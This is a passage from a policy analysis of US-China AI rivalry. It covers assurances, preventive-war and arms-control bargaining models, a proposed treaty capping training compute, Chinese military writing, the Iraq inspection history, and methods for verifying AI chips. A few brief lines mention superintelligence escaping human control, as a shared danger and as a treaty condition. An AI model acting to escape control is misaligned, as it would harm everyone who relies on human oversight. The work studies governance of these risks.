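A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the leader will gain one, or that the leader would use one against it. The discussion so far has set aside the first two doubts. Suppose the rival puts the chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage at 30 percent, the chance that the leader would then gain it at 50 percent, and the chance that the leader would then use it against the rival at 40 percent. The overall risk is 6 percent, well under the 20 percent at which the rival would attack in the worked example. If the rival becomes certain that the leader will have the advantage, the risk rises to 40 percent, and the leader's assurances must halve it to bring it down to that threshold.

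A rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could use a temporary arrangement, such as a deposit with a fixed return date, to allow time for a broader settlement. Declaring permanent supremacy works against this because it implies that the rival will always need protection.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could also add decoys, hide weapons and disconnect control systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that superior AI would give a state only limited power to coerce a well-armed nuclear rival.

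If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, they may regard their country's survival as fairly safe already. They could still fear losing markets, influence or a war over territory outside their borders, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state win that kind of war. A promise not to threaten China's survival would not address these fears.

Avoiding a war is also easier than winning cooperation on safety. A rival loses much less by refusing inspectors than by fighting, so a much smaller threat may lead it to refuse. Suppose that what inspectors learn would raise the chance of trampling by 5 percentage points. If being trampled would mean a loss of 100, inspection adds an expected loss of 5, and the rival will agree only if the added safety is worth more than that. Imperfect assurances that halved the extra risk would reduce the expected loss to 2.5, so the rival would accept an agreement that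 gave it added safety worth 3.

### Three strategies that rely less on promises

A government can try to avert an attack on its AI program by making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more rewarding, according to Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Three American proposals from 2026 combine these methods in different proportions, and none relies mainly on promises.

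Mazarr offers a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, improve its intelligence about foreign programs, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for pledges alone to solve the problem, so he relies mainly on resilience, which includes dispersed data centers, stronger cyber defenses and plans for keeping essential services running during an attack. A country that could survive an attack and retaliate would have less reason to fear a rival's sudden breakthrough.

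Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, and it calls for developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.) The strategy's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. Frelinger and Mueller do not intend it to win the race or slow it down.

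*AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to economic strength. On this view, a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security, and nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely. The United States should still try to lead in AI, but it could accept several centers of power and use less punitive economic measures.

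Rideout would do the least to reassure a rival. It would make the leader harder to hurt, and the rival might see this as losing its last means of stopping a bid for supremacy. Resilience reassures both sides only if both have it. Mazarr's plan is better in this respect because it aims at "staying even in AI progress" and includes cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Lonergan and Jensen propose no signals to China, but their policy would change the American aim. A government that feels safe without permanent supremacy has less reason to stop others from catching up. China still wouldn't know whether the next administration would feel the same way.

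### Agreements with a way out

A rival that fears permanent inferiority may accept a limit more readily if it knows how the limit will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this problem for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke assumes that China and NATO's members sign it while the United States is about seven months ahead.

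Earlier treaties give little guidance. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They deal mainly with members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

A good condition for raising the cap would reflect the actual danger, let both sides verify that it had been met, and leave governments some freedom to change their minds. Ideally, it would also have worked before. Finke finds no condition that does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger. Progress in safety research and in preparing society for AI reflects the danger best, but governments could disagree about whether there had been enough.

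Finke therefore recommends a mixture:

- The cap lasts for five years, and during that time a new international organization proposes conditions for relaxing it.
- The conditions must address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
- If governments cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they can extend the treaty by two years or let it end.
- A member can withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events require it.

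The notice period for withdrawing from the treaty is based on how quickly an outside country could become a competitor. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond if an outsider started building one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

A common cap would not freeze the American advantage, because Chinese developers could reach the same ceiling a few months after American ones, although the Americans might keep a lead in algorithms. China faces a greater risk when the cap ends and the state with the most chips could move ahead at once. Finke notes that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing. A deadline also strengthens the side that would gain more from having no treaty, since a leader that still wanted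 permanent supremacy could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to lapse.

The four-month notice period has a similar weakness, because Finke based it on the time an outsider would need to build a data center. A leader that already had the chips could be ready to train larger models the day it was allowed to. The United States used such a clause to leave the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002, citing the threat from terrorists and hostile smaller states.

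Raising the cap in steps, as Finke envisions, would reduce this danger by avoiding the sudden shift in power that makes bargaining fail. China could also check after each step whether the United States was still honoring the agreement. This would work only if neither side could easily skip to the last step.

### Assurances from a state that seeks permanent supremacy

The main objection to all these proposals is that a rival has little reason to believe assurances from a government that officially seeks permanent supremacy, or even the "enduring" advantage in AI that the June 2026 memorandum commits the United States to.

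The policy and the promise are logically compatible, since a state could have an unchallengeable advantage and still leave other countries alone. But a rival will wonder why anyone would work so hard for an advantage they did not mean to use. That suspicion means the leader must put up a larger deposit to reassure the rival. If the declaration convinces the rival that the leader values domination at 150 instead of 100, a deposit of 110 is no longer enough, because the leader would still be 40 ahead after losing it.

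Permanent supremacy also conflicts with reassurance in a more basic way, because it would take away other countries' means of punishing a broken promise, including the host country's power to destroy the chips. The leader can therefore offer strong assurances only by giving up some of its supremacy, although it might keep a long lead.

Supporters of the American policy could reply that nuclear weapons already supply the missing penalty for breaking a promise. If China can always retaliate, Washington has good reason to keep its promises even with an "enduring" advantage in AI, so Beijing can believe them. This reply is reasonable as long as China trusts its arsenal. To protect that trust, the United States could promise not to use AI against Chinese submarines or nuclear command systems, but it would then have to accept an explicit exception to its pursuit of advantage.

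Softer language would prove little. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances "cheap talk" because an aggressive government can give them as easily as a restrained one. They still see value in regular meetings, where a rival could learn over time whether American aims were changing.

Their appendices contain one case in which a signal does reveal the leader's intentions. Suppose an aggressive leader would lose 30 by leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might later catch up. If it must put down a deposit of 125, it loses 25 if it pays and breaks its promise, 30 if it pays and keeps its promise, and 20 in a preventive war if it refuses to pay, so it refuses. A restrained leader pays the deposit, keeps its promise and loses nothing, so the rival can tell the two apart.

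A government committed to permanent supremacy resembles the leader that refuses a serious penalty, since it has said it does not want anyone to catch up. If it rejected every such penalty, a rival could reasonably conclude that it meant what it said. Accepting one would be much better evidence than any speech that its real aims were milder than its official policy.

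## Do rivals believe that lasting supremacy is possible?

In September 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, President Trump said that the United States was leading China and everyone else in AI "and will continue to do so". Chinese leaders have reason to fear that prospect only if they think it could come true. If they expect to catch up within a few years, they have less reason to hide their laboratories from inspectors or to fear that an agreed limit will keep them in second place permanently. In the bargaining model, too, a deal becomes impossible only when the rival expects a large and sudden loss of strength.

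Confidence that it can catch up doesn't make a rival keen to cooperate, though. China might prefer to catch up before negotiating, and it would resist any cap that stopped it from doing so. Chinese leaders could also believe only half of the American claim that a lead in AI would be both lasting and decisive. They might expect the United States to stay ahead for decades but trust their nuclear arsenal to keep China safe, or they might think AI could be decisive but expect to have the same systems a few months later.

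### When a state would attack to stop a shift in power

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the arrival of AGI would tempt governments to go to war. The AI newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in their framework. The middle column of the table gives the expectation that would make an attack more likely. The last column extends the framework to a decision Burdette and Demelash did not study, whether to refuse inspections or limits.

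| Variable | An attack is more likely if the state expects | Effect on safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The coming shift in power | A large, fast and lasting change | The same expectation is a reason to refuse |
| How well an attack would work | To stop the other side's program | Little, since refusing requires no attack |
| What an attack would cost | Little retaliation | Little, since refusing is cheap |
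| Whether conflict is inevitable | The other side to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The same expectation is a reason to refuse |

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Before attacking, leaders would have to believe that the shift in power was irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war just as deadly. War is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to develop it to keep its advantage. War is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because the state that is behind then has time to catch up.

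The low probability of war is only a weak reason to expect safety agreements, because two of the four variables deter a government from launching missiles but hardly deter it from turning inspectors away. A Chinese government only mildly worried about American supremacy would never bomb a data center over it, but might well refuse to let inspectors into its own data centers.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding for preventive attacks generally. Most of the debate about sabotage assumes that the frightened rival strikes first. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the rival also has to worry that the leader will attack when it is about to lose its monopoly, especially if the leader has sworn never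 to let anyone catch up. Expecting to catch up is then less reassuring, because the years just before the rival does so could be the most dangerous.

### Would China expect to lose everything?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, is about 70 percent confident that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence while no other country had anything similar. Near-total disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. The 70 percent is Delaney's confidence about what China would believe, and Chinese officials might give quite different odds of being disempowered.

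The main reason for the forecast is that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems took over AI research. Delaney expects this to take months or years, which would give China time to notice, and doubts that American laboratories could keep Chinese spies out. A superintelligence that escaped American control would be as bad for China as an American victory. American promises of good behavior would not remove China's fear of such an escape, but cooperation on safety might reduce it. This fear is therefore one of the few that should make a rival more willing to cooperate.

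There are also good reasons to doubt that lasting supremacy is possible. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what an American laboratory has built, but it is much harder to predict how that will affect the balance of power. And an attempt to disable China's nuclear arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

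Delaney adds that the size of the gap matters more than who finishes first, so a one-week lead would not give the United States supremacy. If China can follow closely, or steal American models until late in the race, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China has no need to attack. The weakness in this plan is that China has fewer chips, so it could run fewer copies of the same models.

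Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that a China expecting disempowerment would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplying these by a third estimate gives about 25 percent. This is hard to compare with the "low" probability given by Burdette and Demelash, which is for war, while Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The multiplication also treats the three estimates as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected fierce American retaliation.

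### Whether an AI lead could be decisive

American enthusiasts have described the power of advanced AI in terms that would frighten any rival who believed them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Aschenbrenner's claim that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". It also cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compared a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

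Fearon gives the fullest reply in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because bombs can travel by other routes. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defenses, and a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

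Nuclear weapons also change which strengths matter. Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy. The United States has an overwhelming lead over it in almost everything, yet can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

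North Korea is good evidence that a state can have lasting superiority over a rival without controlling it. But it also counts against the idea that a rival who feels safe will cooperate, since the regime still keeps inspectors out even though its arsenal has made it more secure.

Turning ideas into military power also takes time. A design for a better drone swarm still needs factories, then thousands of decisions about how soldiers will use it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and netting. A superhuman planner might find the best available risky plan, as German generals arguably did when they attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, but it could still fail. France and Britain could have cut off the attacking force if they had understood the plan sooner. Even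 a complete battlefield victory might not last, as the United States learned when it tried to remake the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq.

AI may help the side hiding weapons as well as the side searching for them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarizes Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". Missiles and submarines would then be harder to find.

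Most of these arguments depend on the defender having time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nuclear forces change slowly. American shipbuilders formally began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, an opponent might find ways to defeat such a submarine faster than its owner could modify it. China would face the same problem, and countermeasures that work in principle do little to reassure a government that can't build them in time.

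Fearon refuses to grant superintelligence every power that physics allows, because he thinks nobody could then discuss policy sensibly. Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. His argument is much stronger for the AI systems that governments can foresee than for a true superintelligence, but it leaves anyone who claims that a lead of a few months would be decisive with a lot to prove.

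A rival can act on its fears without settling whether lasting supremacy is possible. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the mere impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. Weisiger concludes that the pursuit of military AI will be politically destabilizing only if leaders believe the more extravagant claims about it. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that faster and more open progress could help governments form shared expectations. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is also dangerous because it makes companies and governments cut corners. Openness without speed would meet both concerns, but rivals would have to share information, which they tend to refuse to do when they are frightened.

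### The gap in 2026

Chinese leaders see different evidence about the gap with the United States depending on whether they look at models or chips. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in 2026, people in Silicon Valley were shocked at how close Chinese models had come to the American frontier. Officials in Washington argued about whether Chinese companies had come this close through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they had, China would need continued access to American models to stay close, and it would be harder for China to overtake them than to follow them.

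The gap in chips is much wider. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

This matters more as AI takes over the work of building AI. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may already be visible. McGuire put the American lead at about eight months. If AI doubled the pace of American research and Chinese research continued at the old pace, the United States would make 24 months of progress in a year while China made 12. The lead would grow from 8 months of progress to 20.

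Suppose instead that China gets the same boost when its own models reach the same level, eight months after the American ones. The gap in capability would widen for a while, but China would then also progress twice as fast and would still reach each later level eight months after the United States. A lasting American advantage therefore depends on whether a shortage of chips, or something else, denies China the full speed-up. Chinese officials could find grounds for confidence in Kimi K3 and grounds for worry in Lin's figures.

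### What Chinese sources reveal

Official Chinese statements rarely mention AGI. The plan that the government published in August 2025 calls for wide use of AI, with targets of 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Kyle Chan of RAND notes that AGI did not come up in Xi Jinping's Politburo study session in April 2025. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues instead that AGI has quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. But much of the evidence for this depends on a Chinese phrase that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and most of the documents make better sense with the second meaning. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

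The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of a state-led Chinese AGI project. That makes it less likely that Chinese leaders see permanent American supremacy as imminent, since a government that did would probably be racing or visibly preparing for defeat. But this is weak evidence, because Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see what was happening in the defense sector.

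Military writers are more alarmed. In January 2025 the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published a full-page article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), by two scholars at China's National Defense University. Hu is a former major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, and expect it to favor attackers so strongly that striking first becomes the best defense. If the two sides are unequal, they write, the weaker one may have no chance to act at all. Their closing advice includes learning how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI.

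This is close to the fear that American strategists attribute to China, but Rong and Hu don't say that the United States will gain a permanent advantage. They warn that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. They also doubt that humans could control an AI more intelligent than themselves, and insist that such an AI remain under human oversight. A Chinese officer persuaded by the article would have reasons both to prepare for an American attack and to talk to Americans about safety.

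The newspaper's editors check that articles fit military and party positions, so the party tolerated these ideas in print. But the article is neither a secret assessment nor a statement of policy, and party leaders may not share its ideas. Its English translator found no visible follow-up, and Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

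The PLA's plans and purchases may be better evidence of what it believes than its scholars' publications. According to RAND (2026), the PLA regards the integration of AI, which it calls "intelligentization", as central to modernization, and wants to match or surpass the American military by the middle of the century. That goal implies that it does not officially accept that American superiority will last. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other uses. These requests are consistent with an army that expects to compete, although a frightened army might make the same ones.

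The PLA responded similarly to Google DeepMind. Chinese military researchers had treated the company's success at Go as a sign of American power. But the PLA also took AlphaGo's victory as proof that AI could help with wargaming, according to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024). A Chinese wargaming system called AlphaWar then drew on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at a superhuman level. The PLA's decision to imitate an American breakthrough suggests that its researchers didn't think the lead was beyond reach.

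Chinese commentators who write for foreign readers tend to object to American aims more than they predict that America will achieve them. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" when American officials suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao thinks Washington contradicts itself by seeking to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, but he also criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for talks. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, China has repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but neither country is willing to look weak. The commentary describes the situation as worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries want to do more than preserve the status quo.

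None of these writers is a reliable guide to what Xi Jinping believes. China's government would be reluctant to admit that it feared permanent inferiority, and it could complain about hegemony to win support abroad even if it felt confident. The public evidence suggests that China's leaders more likely expect to narrow the gap than to remain subordinate. A sudden American breakthrough could change their minds quickly, because the military arguments for alarm have already been published.

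### Surveys and crisis exercises

Survey experiments can test how people interpret a rival's behavior. Researchers could tell some respondents only that the rival leads in AI, tell others that it has also vowed to stay ahead forever, and compare how many in each group would accept inspections.

An experiment on members of the public could indicate the mood a leader would face when defending an agreement, but it couldn't show what Chinese leaders think about AI. Leaders, unlike the public, receive intelligence reports and have to answer for a failed treaty or a lost war. They may be better at separating a slogan from a plan, or worse if their advisers gain from exaggerating the threat.

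Crisis exercises come somewhat closer to real decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The exercise didn't assign these beliefs at random, so participants who were already hawkish may have been more likely to hold them. It also dealt only with American choices. If Chinese officials react the same way, convincing them that an American lead will be decisive would probably make them act faster and consult less, which would leave little time to negotiate inspections.

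## Why a weaker state may refuse inspection

A government with no forbidden weapons may still keep inspectors out, because they would see things besides weapons. Coe and Vaynman built a formal model of arms control around this problem to explain why countries spend so much on arms when an agreement not to build them would leave everyone richer.

### Open or closed

The model has two states, one that might secretly build a new capability and one that wants to check for this and prevent it. The model doesn't require either to be stronger, but here the first is the rival and the second is the leader. As in Powell's model, they divide a benefit worth 1 a year and discount the future by δ.

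The leader begins each round by offering a division of the benefit or by taking costly action, such as war, sanctions, a plot against the rival's government or an arms build-up of its own. If the leader makes an offer, the rival chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and whether to accept. A rival that accepts can then invest in the forbidden capability. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The leader finds out at once if the attempt succeeds, and detects a failed attempt with probability τ. The leader can monitor a closed rival only with spies and satellites, so τ is low. An open rival admits inspectors, which raises τ.

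Without a deal, the rival refuses to admit inspectors because the leader could use what they learned against it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman prove in their appendix that the rival refuses even when both sides know it is arming. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding a weapon.

A deal has to make honesty worthwhile. If the rival is closed, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

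S is what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most the leader can offer as a reward for compliance. W is the value of the rival's position if it gained the new capability, and V is what the rival would have if the deal collapsed. The left side is the reward the rival risks losing, multiplied by the chance of detection and discounted by a year. The right side is the expected gain from one round of cheating.

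Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, τ = 0.3, S = 2 and k = 0.1. The left side is then 0.79. If the gain from successful cheating (W − V) is 4, the right side is 0.62, and a deal is possible without inspectors. If the gain is 8, the right side is 1.34, and the deal fails unless the chance of detection rises to about 0.68.

Inspectors could make cheating detectable enough for a deal to work. If they learned only whether the rival was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the leader would see the rival start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying the deal.

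Because inspectors do learn other things, an open deal must also meet a security condition. It has to give each side at least as much as that side could get by breaking the deal. The leader could exploit what the inspectors had learned and start a conflict worth L to it. The rival could expel the inspectors and then arm. The deal is safe only if the benefit is large enough to cover both alternatives:

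1 + δL − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the current year's benefit, which the two sides have already divided. With δ = 0.9, the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. Suppose that a conflict without prior inspections would destroy 2 of that, leaving the leader with 6.5 and the rival with 1.5.

| | Cheating gains 4 | Cheating gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection needed | 0.18 | 0.68 |
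| Most that inspections can safely add to the leader's value in a conflict | 1.31 | 0.51 |

The more a rival can gain by cheating and arming, the more closely it must be inspected, but the less inspectors can safely learn, because the rival needs better terms to stay in the deal. The required chance of detection is also higher than 0.68 if inspections weaken the rival. If they shifted 0.5 of the value in a conflict from the rival to the leader, the rival would gain even more from arming, and the required chance would be about 0.74. If they shifted 0.6, the deal would fail even if detection were certain.

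### How a bid for supremacy changes the bargain

A rival that expects to stay second forever has more to gain from cheating with a secret program than one that expects to catch up anyway. But fear of subordination does not by itself prevent a deal. Suppose this fear lowers V by 1 and the leader gains nothing. S then rises by 1, because a breakdown would waste more. This adds 0.40 to the left side of the closed-deal condition and only 0.18 to the right, so a deal becomes easier. If the leader instead gains what the rival loses, as a leader seeking supremacy hopes to, S stays the same and a deal becomes harder.

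The leading state's aims also affect how it would use what inspectors learn. The model does not include intentions, but a state content to be ahead has less need to find targets for sabotage or an embargo than one that wants to hold its rival down. Chinese officials might therefore refuse inspectors from a government that meant to stay ahead forever, even if they would accept the same inspection from one that only wanted to stay safe.

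Coe and Vaynman expect the transparency–security trade-off to be worst in secretive states, where the press reveals little and the armed forces run the places that inspectors need to see. The same inspections could therefore harm the security of China more than that of the United States.

### Iraq's weapons inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency and a special commission called UNSCOM were to verify that Iraq had complied, and sanctions would remain until it had. Saddam Hussein secretly destroyed most of his undeclared weapons that year, along with records that could have proved their destruction. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured Iraqi records, he expected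 a short inspection and wanted to admit only what the inspectors already knew.

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew many of the remaining secrets, fled to Jordan and talked. Iraqi officials packed the hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded years later that this had been a real attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, the information convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things and was probably still doing it.

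UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq concealed its weapons. That led it to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons but were also where he lived, and to the security service that had hidden the weapons programs. The same service protected Saddam, so anyone who confirmed that it had stopped hiding weapons would also learn how it guarded him.

Saddam had good reason to fear that inspections could help his enemies overthrow him. The United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to do so. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the palaces and the security service. Few American officials realized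 how much the fear of a coup mattered, and senior ones took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons.

In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly called for a change of government in Iraq and rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Iraq had announced in August that it would stop cooperating, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Shortly before the break, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw". He let inspectors back in in late 2002, but the United States invaded the following March and found no such weapons.

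*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on another explanation for Iraq's behavior, that Saddam came to believe compliance would never end the sanctions. He told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." The two explanations are compatible, since fear of a coup explains which sites Iraq kept closed and despair about sanctions explains why it ended the inspections altogether. But American suspicion had some basis, because Saddam planned to restart his weapons programs once the sanctions were gone.

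Iraq's case is good evidence that a state can refuse inspection because it fears what the inspectors' government wants. It is weaker evidence about the effect of declarations, because the United States combined its threats with covert action, and Iraq was obstructing inspectors as early as 1991. China is also far stronger than Iraq was, has nuclear weapons and could demand to inspect American sites in return. Saddam's complaint about sanctions may apply to China more directly than his fear of a coup. If Chinese leaders expect American chip controls to remain whatever they do, they have little to gain from inspections, and a government committed to staying ahead permanently cannot easily promise to lift those controls.

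### Why technology with many uses is harder to inspect

How much a visit reveals depends partly on the technology. To judge how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, Vaynman and Volpe look at a technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart by all four criteria, since an operator can switch a data center from civilian to military work without moving any equipment.

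When a technology is widely used, inspectors may find weaknesses in similar equipment elsewhere, notice other secrets at the same site, pick up trade secrets, or learn how much the country could produce in a war. A large AI data center, for example, might serve a bank, a carmaker and an intelligence agency. Nuclear plants are more isolated. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their defenses.

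Negotiators can respond by limiting what inspectors see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors at one factory used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. An AI treaty would need a similar device that confirms one fact about a data center and reveals nothing else.

### What AI verification would reveal

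A treaty that limits computing power must track new chips, check what known data centers are doing and find any hidden ones (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The methods for these tasks differ greatly in how much they would reveal to a hostile leading state. The last column of the table relies mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rated 20 methods in April 2026, and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The middle column follows from how each method works.

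| Method | What a hostile leader could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Little that it could not learn without a treaty | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip registry | How many advanced chips the rival has, and who owns them | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks on chips | Where the chips are | Software versions need engineering; tamper-resistant ones need research |
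| Visits to data centers | Location, layout, power supply, equipment and security | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know, and which of them might become spies | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | When a site is busy and how much data it moves | Still in research |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Very little if the design is sound; a great deal if it has a back door | Need years of development |

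Inspectors could follow new AI chips from the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They think more work would find most of the rest but leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A chip registry would give the leader an inventory of its rival's computing power, though it would not expose anyone's models. A Chinese company also could not declare smuggled chips without putting its suppliers at risk.

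Governments might first develop some of these methods to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours of data centers that an auditor directs remotely, and short-notice requests to return particular chips. It suggests that using these tools on exports would prepare them for later treaties. This makes technical sense, but China would first encounter the tools as part of an American embargo and might then find it hard to see them as neutral.

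Hidden data centers are the hardest problem. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because they need unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

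Whether a site of that size matters depends on where a treaty caps training. Proposed caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the lowest cap in three days but would need about eight years to reach the highest. As better algorithms lead governments to lower the cap, inspectors will have to search smaller buildings, and the rival will have to open far more of its economy to them.

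Inspectors could visit known sites now, but these visits create the problem that Iraq faced. Interviews with staff do too, since an inspector who may speak privately to engineers can also recruit them as spies. A neutral agency could carry out the inspections and report only whether the rival was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to trust the agency to be fair and to keep spies out, as UNSCOM was supposed to do in Iraq.

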